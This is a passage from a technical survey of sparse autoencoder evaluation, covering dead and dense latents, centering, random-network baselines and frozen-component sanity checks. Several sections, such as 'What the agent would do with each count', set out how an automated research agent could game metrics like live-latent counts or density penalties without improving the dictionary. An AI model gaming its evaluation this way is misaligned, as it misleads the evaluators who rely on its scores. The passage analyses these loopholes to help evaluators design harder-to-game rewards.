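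Description length doesn't necessarily prevent absorption either. In the earlier parent–child example, coding each latent separately takes 1.098 bits without absorption and 1.008 bits with it. A code that sends the child only when the parent is present takes 0.992 bits and keeps both latents intact, but ordinary SAEs don't use one. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare SAEs with block-sparse codes, which switch on small groups of latents together. A group can represent a continuous feature without tiling it, and the descriptions were shortest with groups of two to four latents.

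Bricken and colleagues initially wanted to guide their work with a measure of total information, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Some runs with an L0 in the hundreds scored better on it than much sparser runs because their reconstruction error was low.

A fixed width is therefore safer for a reward. Description length is more useful for comparing finished SAEs with different widths or structures, as long as the evaluator sets the target error, precision and maximum width before the agent starts.

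## Dead latents and dense latents

An SAE with a fixed width may not use all of its latents. A dead latent never fires over a stated number of inputs, so it wastes a place in the dictionary. A dense latent fires on a large share of inputs, commonly more than 10 percent of tokens, which seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse code. Both are easy to count and could be added to a reward, but lower counts don't necessarily mean a better SAE. An SAE can have fewer dead latents without having a better dictionary, and some dense latents carry information that the model uses.

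### Why a dead latent stays dead

When a latent doesn't fire on an input, a small change to its encoder weights usually leaves its value at zero, so those weights get no gradient. Its decoder direction gets none either, because the decoder gradient is proportional to the latent's value. This does no harm if the latent fires on other inputs, but a latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so its weights stop improving.

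*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a latent can be dead. A latent is dead-by-ReLU if its pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before applying the nonlinearity, is negative on every input. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead-by-TopK, meaning its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest.

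Dead latents can make up most of a dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and found that up to 90 percent of the latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. They also cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

### How long to wait before calling a latent dead

Researchers use very different windows to decide whether a latent is dead. Gao and colleagues count it as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. Simon and colleagues use 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 held-out examples afterwards.

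The share of latents counted as dead can depend heavily on the number of tokens checked. Suppose an SAE has 16.8 million latents, and 32 of them fire on each token. If all the latents fired equally often, each would fire about once every 524,000 tokens. About 83 percent of them would then count as dead over a window of 100,000 tokens, but almost none would over a window of 10 million.

Simon and colleagues usually trained SAEs with 8,192 latents, 64 of them active on each token, so the average latent fired once every 128 tokens. A window of 100,000 examples is long enough to count dead latents in these SAEs, and they confirmed that the count levels off by then. The window needs to be many times longer than the width divided by L0, so wider or sparser SAEs need a longer one.

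Even with a long window, a latent counted as dead may still fire occasionally. On SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of artificial activations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted dead latents over 1 million samples. The number rose at an L0 of 15 for BatchTopK SAEs and especially for Matryoshka SAEs, even though both had an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. These latents still fired, but far too rarely for the window to detect. They suggest that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima.

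Calling such latents dead is still reasonable in this benchmark, because even the rarest feature is present in about 1 in 2,000 samples, or roughly 500 times in the window. A latent that fires less than once in a million samples therefore misses nearly every occurrence of any feature it might represent. In a language model, nobody knows how rare a real feature can be. A latent that fires once in a million tokens could represent an obscure name or nothing, and the dead count doesn't distinguish the two.

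### Latents that start dead

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on several kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The share of dead latents also ranged from 20 to 80 percent across the layers of a single protein model, ESM3.

The cause was a large constant component in the activations. Suppose one entry of every activation is about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new latent whose encoder weight on the constant entry is −0.01 starts with a pre-activation of about −10. The other entries typically shift the pre-activation by only about 1, so the latent never fires. A latent with a weight of +0.01 fires on every input.

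More generally, if $\mu$ is the average activation and $w_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, the initial pre-activation is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second responds to what the input contains. The paper measures the balance between them as

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry of the activation.

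The initial death rate follows from $\gamma$ if the weights are random and the varying term has a bell-shaped distribution. Across latents, the constant term is then spread $\gamma$ times as widely as the varying term is across inputs. In $N$ inputs, the varying term reaches at most about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A latent is dead-by-ReLU if its constant term is too negative for even the largest variation to overcome, which has probability

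$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With TopK, a latent has to beat most of the other latents and not just zero. The probability that it never does so is approximately

$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

for an SAE with $n$ latents. With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas give these death rates before training:

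| $\gamma$ | Always negative | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The length of the window has little effect on this kind of death. At $\gamma = 8$, increasing it from 10,000 to 1 million inputs lowers the predicted share of always-negative latents only from 32 to 28 percent.

Simon and colleagues compared these predictions with 454 combinations of model and layer from 19 language, vision, protein and DNA models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and initial death was 0.89 for dead-by-TopK and 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU, where 1 would mean that both rank the combinations identically. The ReLU formula overestimated death in some layers whose activations had more extreme values than a bell curve would predict, because those values occasionally activated latents that the formula counted as dead.

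These correlations depend on rescaling every token's activation to a common size before computing $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation across the layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61.

A high $\gamma$ doesn't determine how many latents will be dead after training. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98 percent of their latents dead. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold3 still had 98 percent dead, while ESM3 had 83 percent. AlphaFold3's average activation is 160 times larger than ESM3's in absolute terms, which slows recovery. AlphaFold3's final 98 percent is well above the 72 percent in the paper's main comparison, possibly because that comparison used the best of several learning rates.

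### Why training is slow to revive them

A dead latent can revive only if other parts of the SAE change. Dead-by-TopK latents revive fairly quickly because the latents that dominate at first learn to reconstruct the average activation and then weaken, so other latents can enter the top $k$. In experiments on artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, this took about 200,000 training steps.

Dead-by-ReLU latents need the decoder offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to move toward the average activation, since the encoder subtracts this offset from every input. But the offset moves slowly, because its gradient doesn't grow with the size of the input as an encoder weight's gradient does. Once the active latents can reconstruct the average, there is also little error left to push the offset toward it. On AlphaFold3, one layer of ESM3 and one layer of an image generator, the offset had covered less than 0.3 percent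 of the distance after 100,000 steps.

As the dominant latents become weaker, some other active latents also drop below zero and die. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, these new deaths roughly canceled out the revivals.

### Resampling, auxiliary losses and centering

Resampling gives dead latents new weights at intervals during training, pointing them toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Bricken and colleagues introduced it for ReLU SAEs. Gao and colleagues resampled dead latents four times in their ReLU SAEs, which generally ended with no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs.

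For the TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss called AuxK:

1. Flag every latent that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the main reconstruction's error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Use the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to build an approximation $\hat{e}$ of that error.
4. Add $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the loss with a weight of about 1/32.

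This gives dead latents a gradient toward whatever the SAE currently fails to reconstruct, and uses about 10 percent more compute. Each latent's encoder and decoder also started training in the same direction. With both measures, only 7 percent of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, which is still more than a million of its 16 million latents. The 7 percent figure isn't directly comparable to the 90 percent figure, which comes from a different model and a narrower SAE.

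On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, about 75 percent of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25 percent with AuxK. Simon and colleagues then tried mean-centering, which starts $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the center of the activations instead of waiting for training to move it there. With this change, the share of dead latents stayed near zero from the beginning.

The choice of center matters. A few tokens with enormous activations can pull the arithmetic average far from a typical activation. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, is much less sensitive to them. These are the shares of dead latents before training in the four models where the choice made a difference, at the layer where the difference was largest:

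| Model | No centering | Arithmetic average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (vision) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (vision) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (language) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (language) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The latents that centering kept alive were also useful. A centered ESM3 SAE with 2,048 latents had a latent that identified the concept well for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered SAE with 8,192 latents. This result comes from one layer of one protein model, but it is the best evidence here that reviving latents can improve a dictionary.

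Centering isn't enough if the activations vary in very few directions. In the DNA model Evo1, four directions account for 99 percent of the variance, so latents that don't point along them rarely reach the top $k$. Centering reduced the share of latents that were initially dead only from 96 to 73 percent. PCA whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, reduced it to zero.

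Centering changes little for most language models, because even without it, a constant component rarely kills latents. Gao and colleagues initialized their offsets at the geometric median and still found up to 90 percent of latents dead in very wide SAEs, so those deaths must have another cause, such as a high learning rate or too much sparsity pressure. Simon and colleagues found that a strong L1 penalty killed about 80 percent of the latents in a centered ReLU SAE that had no dead latents at the start of training.

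Matryoshka SAEs need a different auxiliary loss. The usual one trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the full dictionary, but a latent in the smallest nested dictionary has to reduce that dictionary's error, which is much larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso computed a separate auxiliary loss for each nested dictionary, which reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAEs, especially at low L0. An agent comparing Matryoshka SAEs with other designs at low L0 could therefore reject them because of a training problem that can be partly fixed.

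### What dead latents cost on the frontier

Dead latents affect the sparsity–reconstruction frontier only by making the SAE effectively narrower. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of the cost, assuming that an SAE with dead latents performs like a narrower one with none. For 131,000 latents with 32 active, the predicted increases in reconstruction error are:

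| Share of latents dead | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 24% |

An agent rewarded for improving the sparsity-reconstruction frontier therefore has a reason to fix widespread latent death, but little reason to revive the last 10 percent. The gain would be less than 1 percent, which is smaller than the gap between OrtSAE and BatchTopK. If those latents would have represented rare features, their absence would hardly affect the score.

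### When an SAE imitates principal components

Dense latents appear when an SAE is allowed to use many latents at once. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data varies most, and the first $k$ of these give the best reconstruction possible from $k$ fixed directions. An SAE could approximate this by learning roughly $k$ directions and using them on nearly every input. This is a poor solution when $k$ is small, because different inputs need different directions, but it becomes competitive as $k$ approaches the number of entries in the activation.

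Gao and colleagues looked for dense solutions in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries. They averaged the firing rates of the 768 densest latents in each SAE. Dense solutions began to appear at around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$. At that value, adding latents reduced the error much less than usual, and the effects of removing a single latent were no longer limited to a few of the model's outputs. Gao and colleagues' informal impression was that these latents were noticeably less interpretable.

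Some density is unavoidable at these settings. The average firing rate of a latent is L0 divided by width, so an SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$ has an average rate of 25 percent. This SAE's latents still scored as easy to explain on one of the paper's automatic measures of interpretability. The measure tests whether simple token patterns predict when a latent fires, and it is easy to predict the firing of a latent that fires very often. An agent rewarded on that measure could improve its score by making latents denser.

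Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result that too high an L0 produces wrong latents also applies here, but the L0 of 200 to 250 they recommend for Gemma 2 2B is probably low enough to avoid this problem. That range is about a tenth of the 2,304 entries in the model's activations, while $k = 256$ is a third of the entries in GPT-2 small's.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Dense latents also appear in much sparser SAEs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether these latents come from the training procedure or from the model. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents' decoder directions from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an equal number of non-dense latents.

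The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. This held with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, since their number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the model's activations, but it doesn't show that each one represents a feature. If an SAE used dense latents only to approximate the few highest-variance directions, as principal components do, removing those directions would also make the dense latents disappear. The paper acknowledges that the latents could span the right subspace without pointing along the model's own directions, and that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

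### Opposed pairs

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared pairs of latents, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. Each latent's score was its highest product with any other latent. Two nearly opposite latents score close to 1 because both similarities are close to −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma.

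Gao and colleagues had seen such pairs and suspected a failure of optimization, with one latent canceling spurious firings of the other. Sun and colleagues instead think that each pair represents a single line through activation space. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs one latent for each sign.

A calculation that appears in neither paper supports this second explanation. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each latent of the pair fires only when the quantity is more than 0.5 from zero on its side. Each latent fires on 31 percent of tokens, and together they miss 3 percent of the variance. A single latent with a constant offset could represent the same quantity, but if it fired on 62 percent of tokens, as the pair does in total, it would miss about 12 percent. Ordinary training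 can therefore produce opposed pairs because they are efficient, without any failure of optimization.

Such a pair uses two latents to represent one feature, or one direction. An evaluator counting a dictionary's features should count the pair once.

### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma Scope SAEs into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the latents represent | Evidence |
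|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Strengthening a latent moved the model's writing toward that topic |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Removing some of them changed how uncertain the predictions were |
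| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed shared an initial character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicted firing with an AUC of about 0.8 in early layers, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75, but no obvious meaning |

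The position latents make the most intuitive sense. A model always needs information about its rough position in a sentence, so a latent for this should fire often. Gao and colleagues examined GPT-2 small SAEs trained in different ways and found that the two densest latents were always the same. One fired on about 40 percent of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35 percent, more strongly near the beginning. A random artifact of training would probably not recur so consistently.

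The best causal evidence concerns the nullspace latents, which made up 40 percent of the dense latents at layer 25. The activity of one opposed pair closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair's direction lowered that uncertainty, and freezing the scaling step that the model applies to its activations reduced this effect. This matches a mechanism for regulating confidence found in earlier work. But other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so being a nullspace latent does not establish a function.

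The interpretation of the context-binding latents is less certain. The researchers had the model continue a text while they strengthened one latent of a pair, then asked another language model which latent's earlier examples the continuation resembled. The second model rated 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. The latent may mark whatever the current topic is, but the results don't rule out that it represents a general property that is hard to describe.

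The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents, and most of the analysis used one family of SAEs on one model, so the paper's title is stronger than the evidence supports. Some dense latents are clearly useful, but for most of them this is still unknown.

### Evidence that some dense latents are artifacts

Work on dead latents suggests one way that training could create dense latents. If activations have a large constant component, latents aligned with it fire on every input from the start of training and learn to reconstruct the average activation long before the decoder offset does. Simon and colleagues found that latents trained on such activations mostly fired either always or never. A constant offset could do the same job as the always-active latents without adding to L0.

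Sun and colleagues report a related pattern in Gemma Scope, where a group of dense latents points in almost the same direction as the decoder offset. These latents may help represent the average activation. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and the constant component in Gemma may be too small to produce the effect. An evaluator could test the explanation by retraining the autoencoder with a centered offset and checking which dense latents disappear.

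Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith proposed a training method in 2025 to remove dense, high-frequency latents from JumpReLU SAEs. Sun and colleagues object that penalties of this kind may suppress real signals. Their objection is reasonable for latents that track position or uncertainty, but weaker for those that only repeat the offset or mix sparse features. A penalty on firing rate doesn't distinguish between these kinds of latents.

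### What the agent would do with each count

The consequences below are inferences from how the scores work, since none of these papers rewarded an agent for either count.

An agent rewarded for live latents can easily earn the reward without improving the dictionary. If a latent counts as dead when it hasn't fired in a window of 10 million tokens, the agent can turn 1,000 dead latents into live ones by making each fire once in that window. This adds only 0.0001 to L0, and the latents need not represent anything. An agent allowed to choose the window could also reduce the number of dead latents by lengthening the window.

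There are also less contrived ways to get a good count from a bad SAE:

- On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no dead latents in Matching Pursuit SAEs at any setting. Adding live latents to a frontier reward would therefore give an agent one more reason to choose these SAEs, despite their poor match to the true features.
- On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, Simon and colleagues got JumpReLU SAEs with no dead latents, but only at an L0 above 640, when the target was 64.

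An evaluator can make the count harder to game by also measuring how much each latent contributes. Gao and colleagues approximate a latent's effect on reconstruction error by its average squared value. Latents that fire once per window would score close to zero. So would latents for rare but real features, so a low score justifies inspecting a latent but doesn't prove that it is useless.

A penalty on dense latents is riskier because an agent can satisfy it by splitting each dense latent into several sparser ones. Suppose a latent for position fires on 40 percent of tokens. The agent could replace it with five latents that each fire on 8 percent of tokens and never together. L0 and reconstruction would stay the same, and no latent would exceed the 10 percent limit, but no single latent would represent position anymore. A smooth penalty has the same problem. If the penalty is the sum of squared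 firing rates, the original latent contributes 0.16, while the five replacements contribute a total of 0.032.

The agent could also drop the signal if the penalty for keeping it outweighed the added reconstruction error. The average squared error might rise only slightly, even if the lost direction helped the model regulate its confidence. Measuring the increase in the model's own loss would catch some of this damage, but it would not detect a split that preserves the reconstruction.

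When a submission has fewer dense latents, the evaluator therefore needs to check what happened to the information the missing ones carried. The evaluator can train a baseline SAE, take the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and measure how well the submission reconstructs the activations in that subspace. Poor reconstruction would mean that the submission has discarded the signal. If reconstruction is good, the evaluator can count how many latents now represent the signal and check whether the decoder offset now accounts for a constant part of it, which would be a real improvement.

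## Comparing with random models and random dictionaries

An SAE's score means little without a null baseline, which is the score the same test gives where there is little or nothing to find. Researchers have built two kinds of null baseline for SAEs. One replaces the trained language model with a model whose weights are random, so nothing the SAE finds can come from the language model's training. The other keeps the trained model but fixes part of the SAE at random values. Several popular scores change surprisingly little in either case.

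### Five versions of the same model

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs were TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ and 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries, and each was trained on 100 million tokens. Each model had five versions that differed in their weights and embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens on entry to the model.

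| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Random, as above | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights | Pythia's own starting embeddings |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token appears |

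In the control, the word "the" enters the model as a different vector every time, so the activations carry no consistent information about the text. Any explanation of a latent should then predict its firing no better than chance.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing, a form of auto-interpretability scoring. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and also acted as the judge. It was given passages with certain tokens marked and had to use the explanation to decide whether the latent fired on those tokens. The marks were correct in some passages and incorrect in others.

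If a latent's explanation is "the color black", the judge should accept a mark on "Black" in "The Black Panthers" and reject one on "Panthers". The score is the AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

### How close the scores were

On Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M and narrowed as models grew. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. In the three smallest models, scores fell from early to late layers for trained and random versions alike. An alternative test, in which the judge only decides whether a passage contains a token that activates the latent, gave similar results.

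Reconstruction followed the same pattern, with the random models' explained variance much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The two re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more than the step 0 version did, especially in the size of the latent values in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomizing preserves the scale of the trained weights, and that scale can change a lot during training. A random baseline that ignores scale could therefore make a score look more sensitive to learning than it is.

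The results held up for SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens for two of the models, and for different SAE widths and values of $k$ on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with an expansion factor of only 2 and $k = 4$ reconstructed much worse than the standard ones but had similar auto-interpretability scores, which is worrying for anyone who uses auto-interpretability as a reward.

Heap and colleagues speculate that the scores rise with model size because the larger models had wider SAEs, whose latents could be more specific. This is plausible, since Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs had about 33,000 latents for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. But Pythia-1B SAEs with only about 4,000 latents still scored well, so width can't be the whole explanation.

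### Token entropy

The random models' latents were mostly simpler. The paper lists nine examples from random versions of Pythia-6.9B, and each fires on one token, such as "papers", "small" or "Stark". Such a latent is easy to explain because the judge only has to look for the token. An explanation can also misdescribe the latent and still score well. One latent in a randomized model fires on "hand", and its explanation refers to body parts and objects held in the hand. Three of the latent's five example passages contain "on the other hand", yet the explanation's AUROC is 0.917.

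To measure this simplicity, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and calculated what share $p_t$ of its total activation falls on each token $t$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent's entropy is 0 if it fires only on "record", $\log 4$ if its activation is spread evenly over four tokens, and higher if the activation spreads further.

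Token entropy did separate the models. It rose with depth in the trained models and stayed low in the random ones. The paper's appendix gives values for two randomly chosen latents at every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B, and averaging them shows why a second measure is necessary:

| Layers | Version | Average AUROC | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 and 8 | Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| | Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.80 | 0.20 |
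| | Control | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 12 and 16 | Trained | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| | Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| | Control | 0.49 | 0.57 |

These averages cover only four to six latents each, so the exact values mean little. Still, at layers 12 and 16, the trained and randomized models differ by only 0.04 in AUROC but by a factor of more than seven in entropy.

A latent that fires on arbitrary tokens has high entropy, and the control has the highest entropy of all, so high entropy isn't good in itself. The trained models differ in having some latents that score well on both entropy and AUROC. One at layer 16 fires on numbers that serve as identifiers, such as those in street addresses, and has an entropy of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.957. In the random models, latents that fired on more varied tokens generally had worse explanations.

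Rewarding an agent only for auto-interpretability would therefore push it toward producing single-token latents. Adding entropy to the reward would discourage this, but the agent could then merge latents for a few unrelated tokens, because entropy measures how widely a latent's activation spreads, regardless of whether the tokens are related. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a proof of concept, not as a direct measure of how abstract a latent is.

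### Why a random network can look sparse

One hypothesis is that text already has sparse structure and a random network preserves it. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few active features, with strengths $z$ and directions in the columns of a matrix $D$, plus some noise $\eta$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\eta$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. An SAE could find them much as it could before, unless $W$ collapses some of the directions together.

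A transformer also has nonlinear steps, which this equation doesn't cover. To see their effect, Heap and colleagues generated three sparse features, compressed them into two dimensions and passed them through a small random network with ReLU. The points lay along distinct arms both before and after the network, but fewer points lay between the arms afterwards. This suggested a second hypothesis, that random networks amplify sparse structure or even create it.

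They tested it on data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. They compared this data with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation, which has no sparse features. They passed both through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. SAEs trained on the inputs needed much less activity to explain the sparse data than the noise, but the difference was small for SAEs trained on the outputs. SAEs also achieved a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction on word embeddings after a random network had transformed them. A good tradeoff can therefore come partly from an untrained network's architecture.

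Heap and colleagues leave open whether preservation or amplification matters more in transformers. For the auto-interpretability scores, their results support preservation. Token identity is the simplest sparse structure, because each position holds exactly one token. When the control removes the fixed link between a token and its vector, AUROC drops to chance. The random models keep that link, and their latents mostly identify single tokens. Amplification could still explain part of the reconstruction results. The control feeds fresh noise into a trained transformer, and a cleaner test would feed it into a random one.

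### Earlier gaps and later replies

Heap and colleagues' result seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The two findings are compatible if the gap in scores is large in small models and shrinks in bigger ones, as it did in Pythia. Bricken and colleagues also found many single-token latents in their random model, for tokens such as "span" and "nature". The other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't explain them convincingly.

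Karvonen, Wright and colleagues had also found in 2024 that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from board games. A rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so sparse structure in text tends to correlate with meaning. A knight fork is a useful concept in chess but doesn't have to be rare. The results may also differ because single-token latents help less with concepts that depend on the whole position. If so, the chess result supports testing SAEs on known concepts that a random model can't simply copy from its input.

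A more basic objection is that an SAE may describe a random network correctly. If the network passes token identities through to later layers, a latent for "papers" accurately describes its activations. Heap and colleagues accept this. Their result is a problem only for people who treat a high score as proof that an SAE has found something the model learned.

Researchers made similar points in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a 2025 forum thread on the first version of the paper. One commenter attributed the similar scores to single-token latents and said that a latent for position in the text would not appear in a random transformer. Another expected the latents from random models to look much worse on closer inspection. The token entropy results mostly support them, and the revised version of the paper claims only that aggregate scores hide the difference.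 However, the trained model also has single-token latents. Of the three examples the paper lists from it, one fires on "Security" and another almost entirely on "Development".

Loss recovered has no useful meaning on a random model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.82. Suppose a random model has a loss of 10.90, and zeroing its activations lowers the loss to 10.82. A reconstruction with a loss of 10.88 would then recover 75 percent, while one that predicts better, with a loss of 10.80, would score −25 percent. Comparison with a random model is therefore useful for reconstruction and auto-interpretability, but not for scores that depend on good predictions.

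### When most SAEs miss the known features

Comparison with a random model shows whether a score depends on what the model learned, but not whether the SAE found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines the second question, first with artificial data and then with partly random SAEs.

The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and came from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 active on average. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so errors couldn't result from having too few latents or too low an average L0. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

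| Feature frequencies | Architecture | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | BatchTopK | about 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 |
| All equal | JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | Almost none |
| All equal | TopK | not compared here | 99.9% |
| From very rare to common | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% |
| From very rare to common | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |

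With unequal frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, which matter most for reconstruction. In this setup, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. The rarest features occur about once in 300,000 samples, so representing them would barely improve reconstruction.

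It is less clear why TopK did so much better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative representations. They don't test this, and the limit doesn't match the data, where the number of active features varies from sample to sample. Based on the theorem in *Sparse but Wrong*, we would expect more mixing from TopK than from BatchTopK. The other architectures might have failed for reasons specific to their training, such as settling into poor solutions early.

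The data is also very hard to decode. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1. With 20 features of strength 1 active, their overlaps add interference of about 0.45 to the reading along any other feature's direction. Around 40 absent features would then read above 1, higher than many of the features that are present, so an encoder that only projected onto the true directions would often select the wrong latents. For Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160, the same calculation gives interference of only about 0.26, so the high failure rate in this experiment may not carry over to language models.

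Korznikov and colleagues ran the same architectures on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features have more realistic correlations. TopK again matched the true features best. It also had the highest explained variance, and at $k = 20$ the two measures ranked all four architectures identically. Explained variance was useful for telling which SAE had found more features, even though it was a poor measure of how many each had found. Matryoshka came last on both measures, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it matched the features best. Such a large disagreement on the same benchmark suggests that training details affect the result as much as the architecture does.

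### Freezing part of the SAE

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three versions that keep one part random:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's decoder direction stays at its random starting value. The encoder trains normally.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
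- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine what each latent responds to stay random. The thresholds and the decoder still train.

They trained these on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 latents, and on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept. The RAVEL score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the other facts unchanged.

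| Model and layer | SAE | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.512 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.493 |
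| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.492 |
| Llama, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

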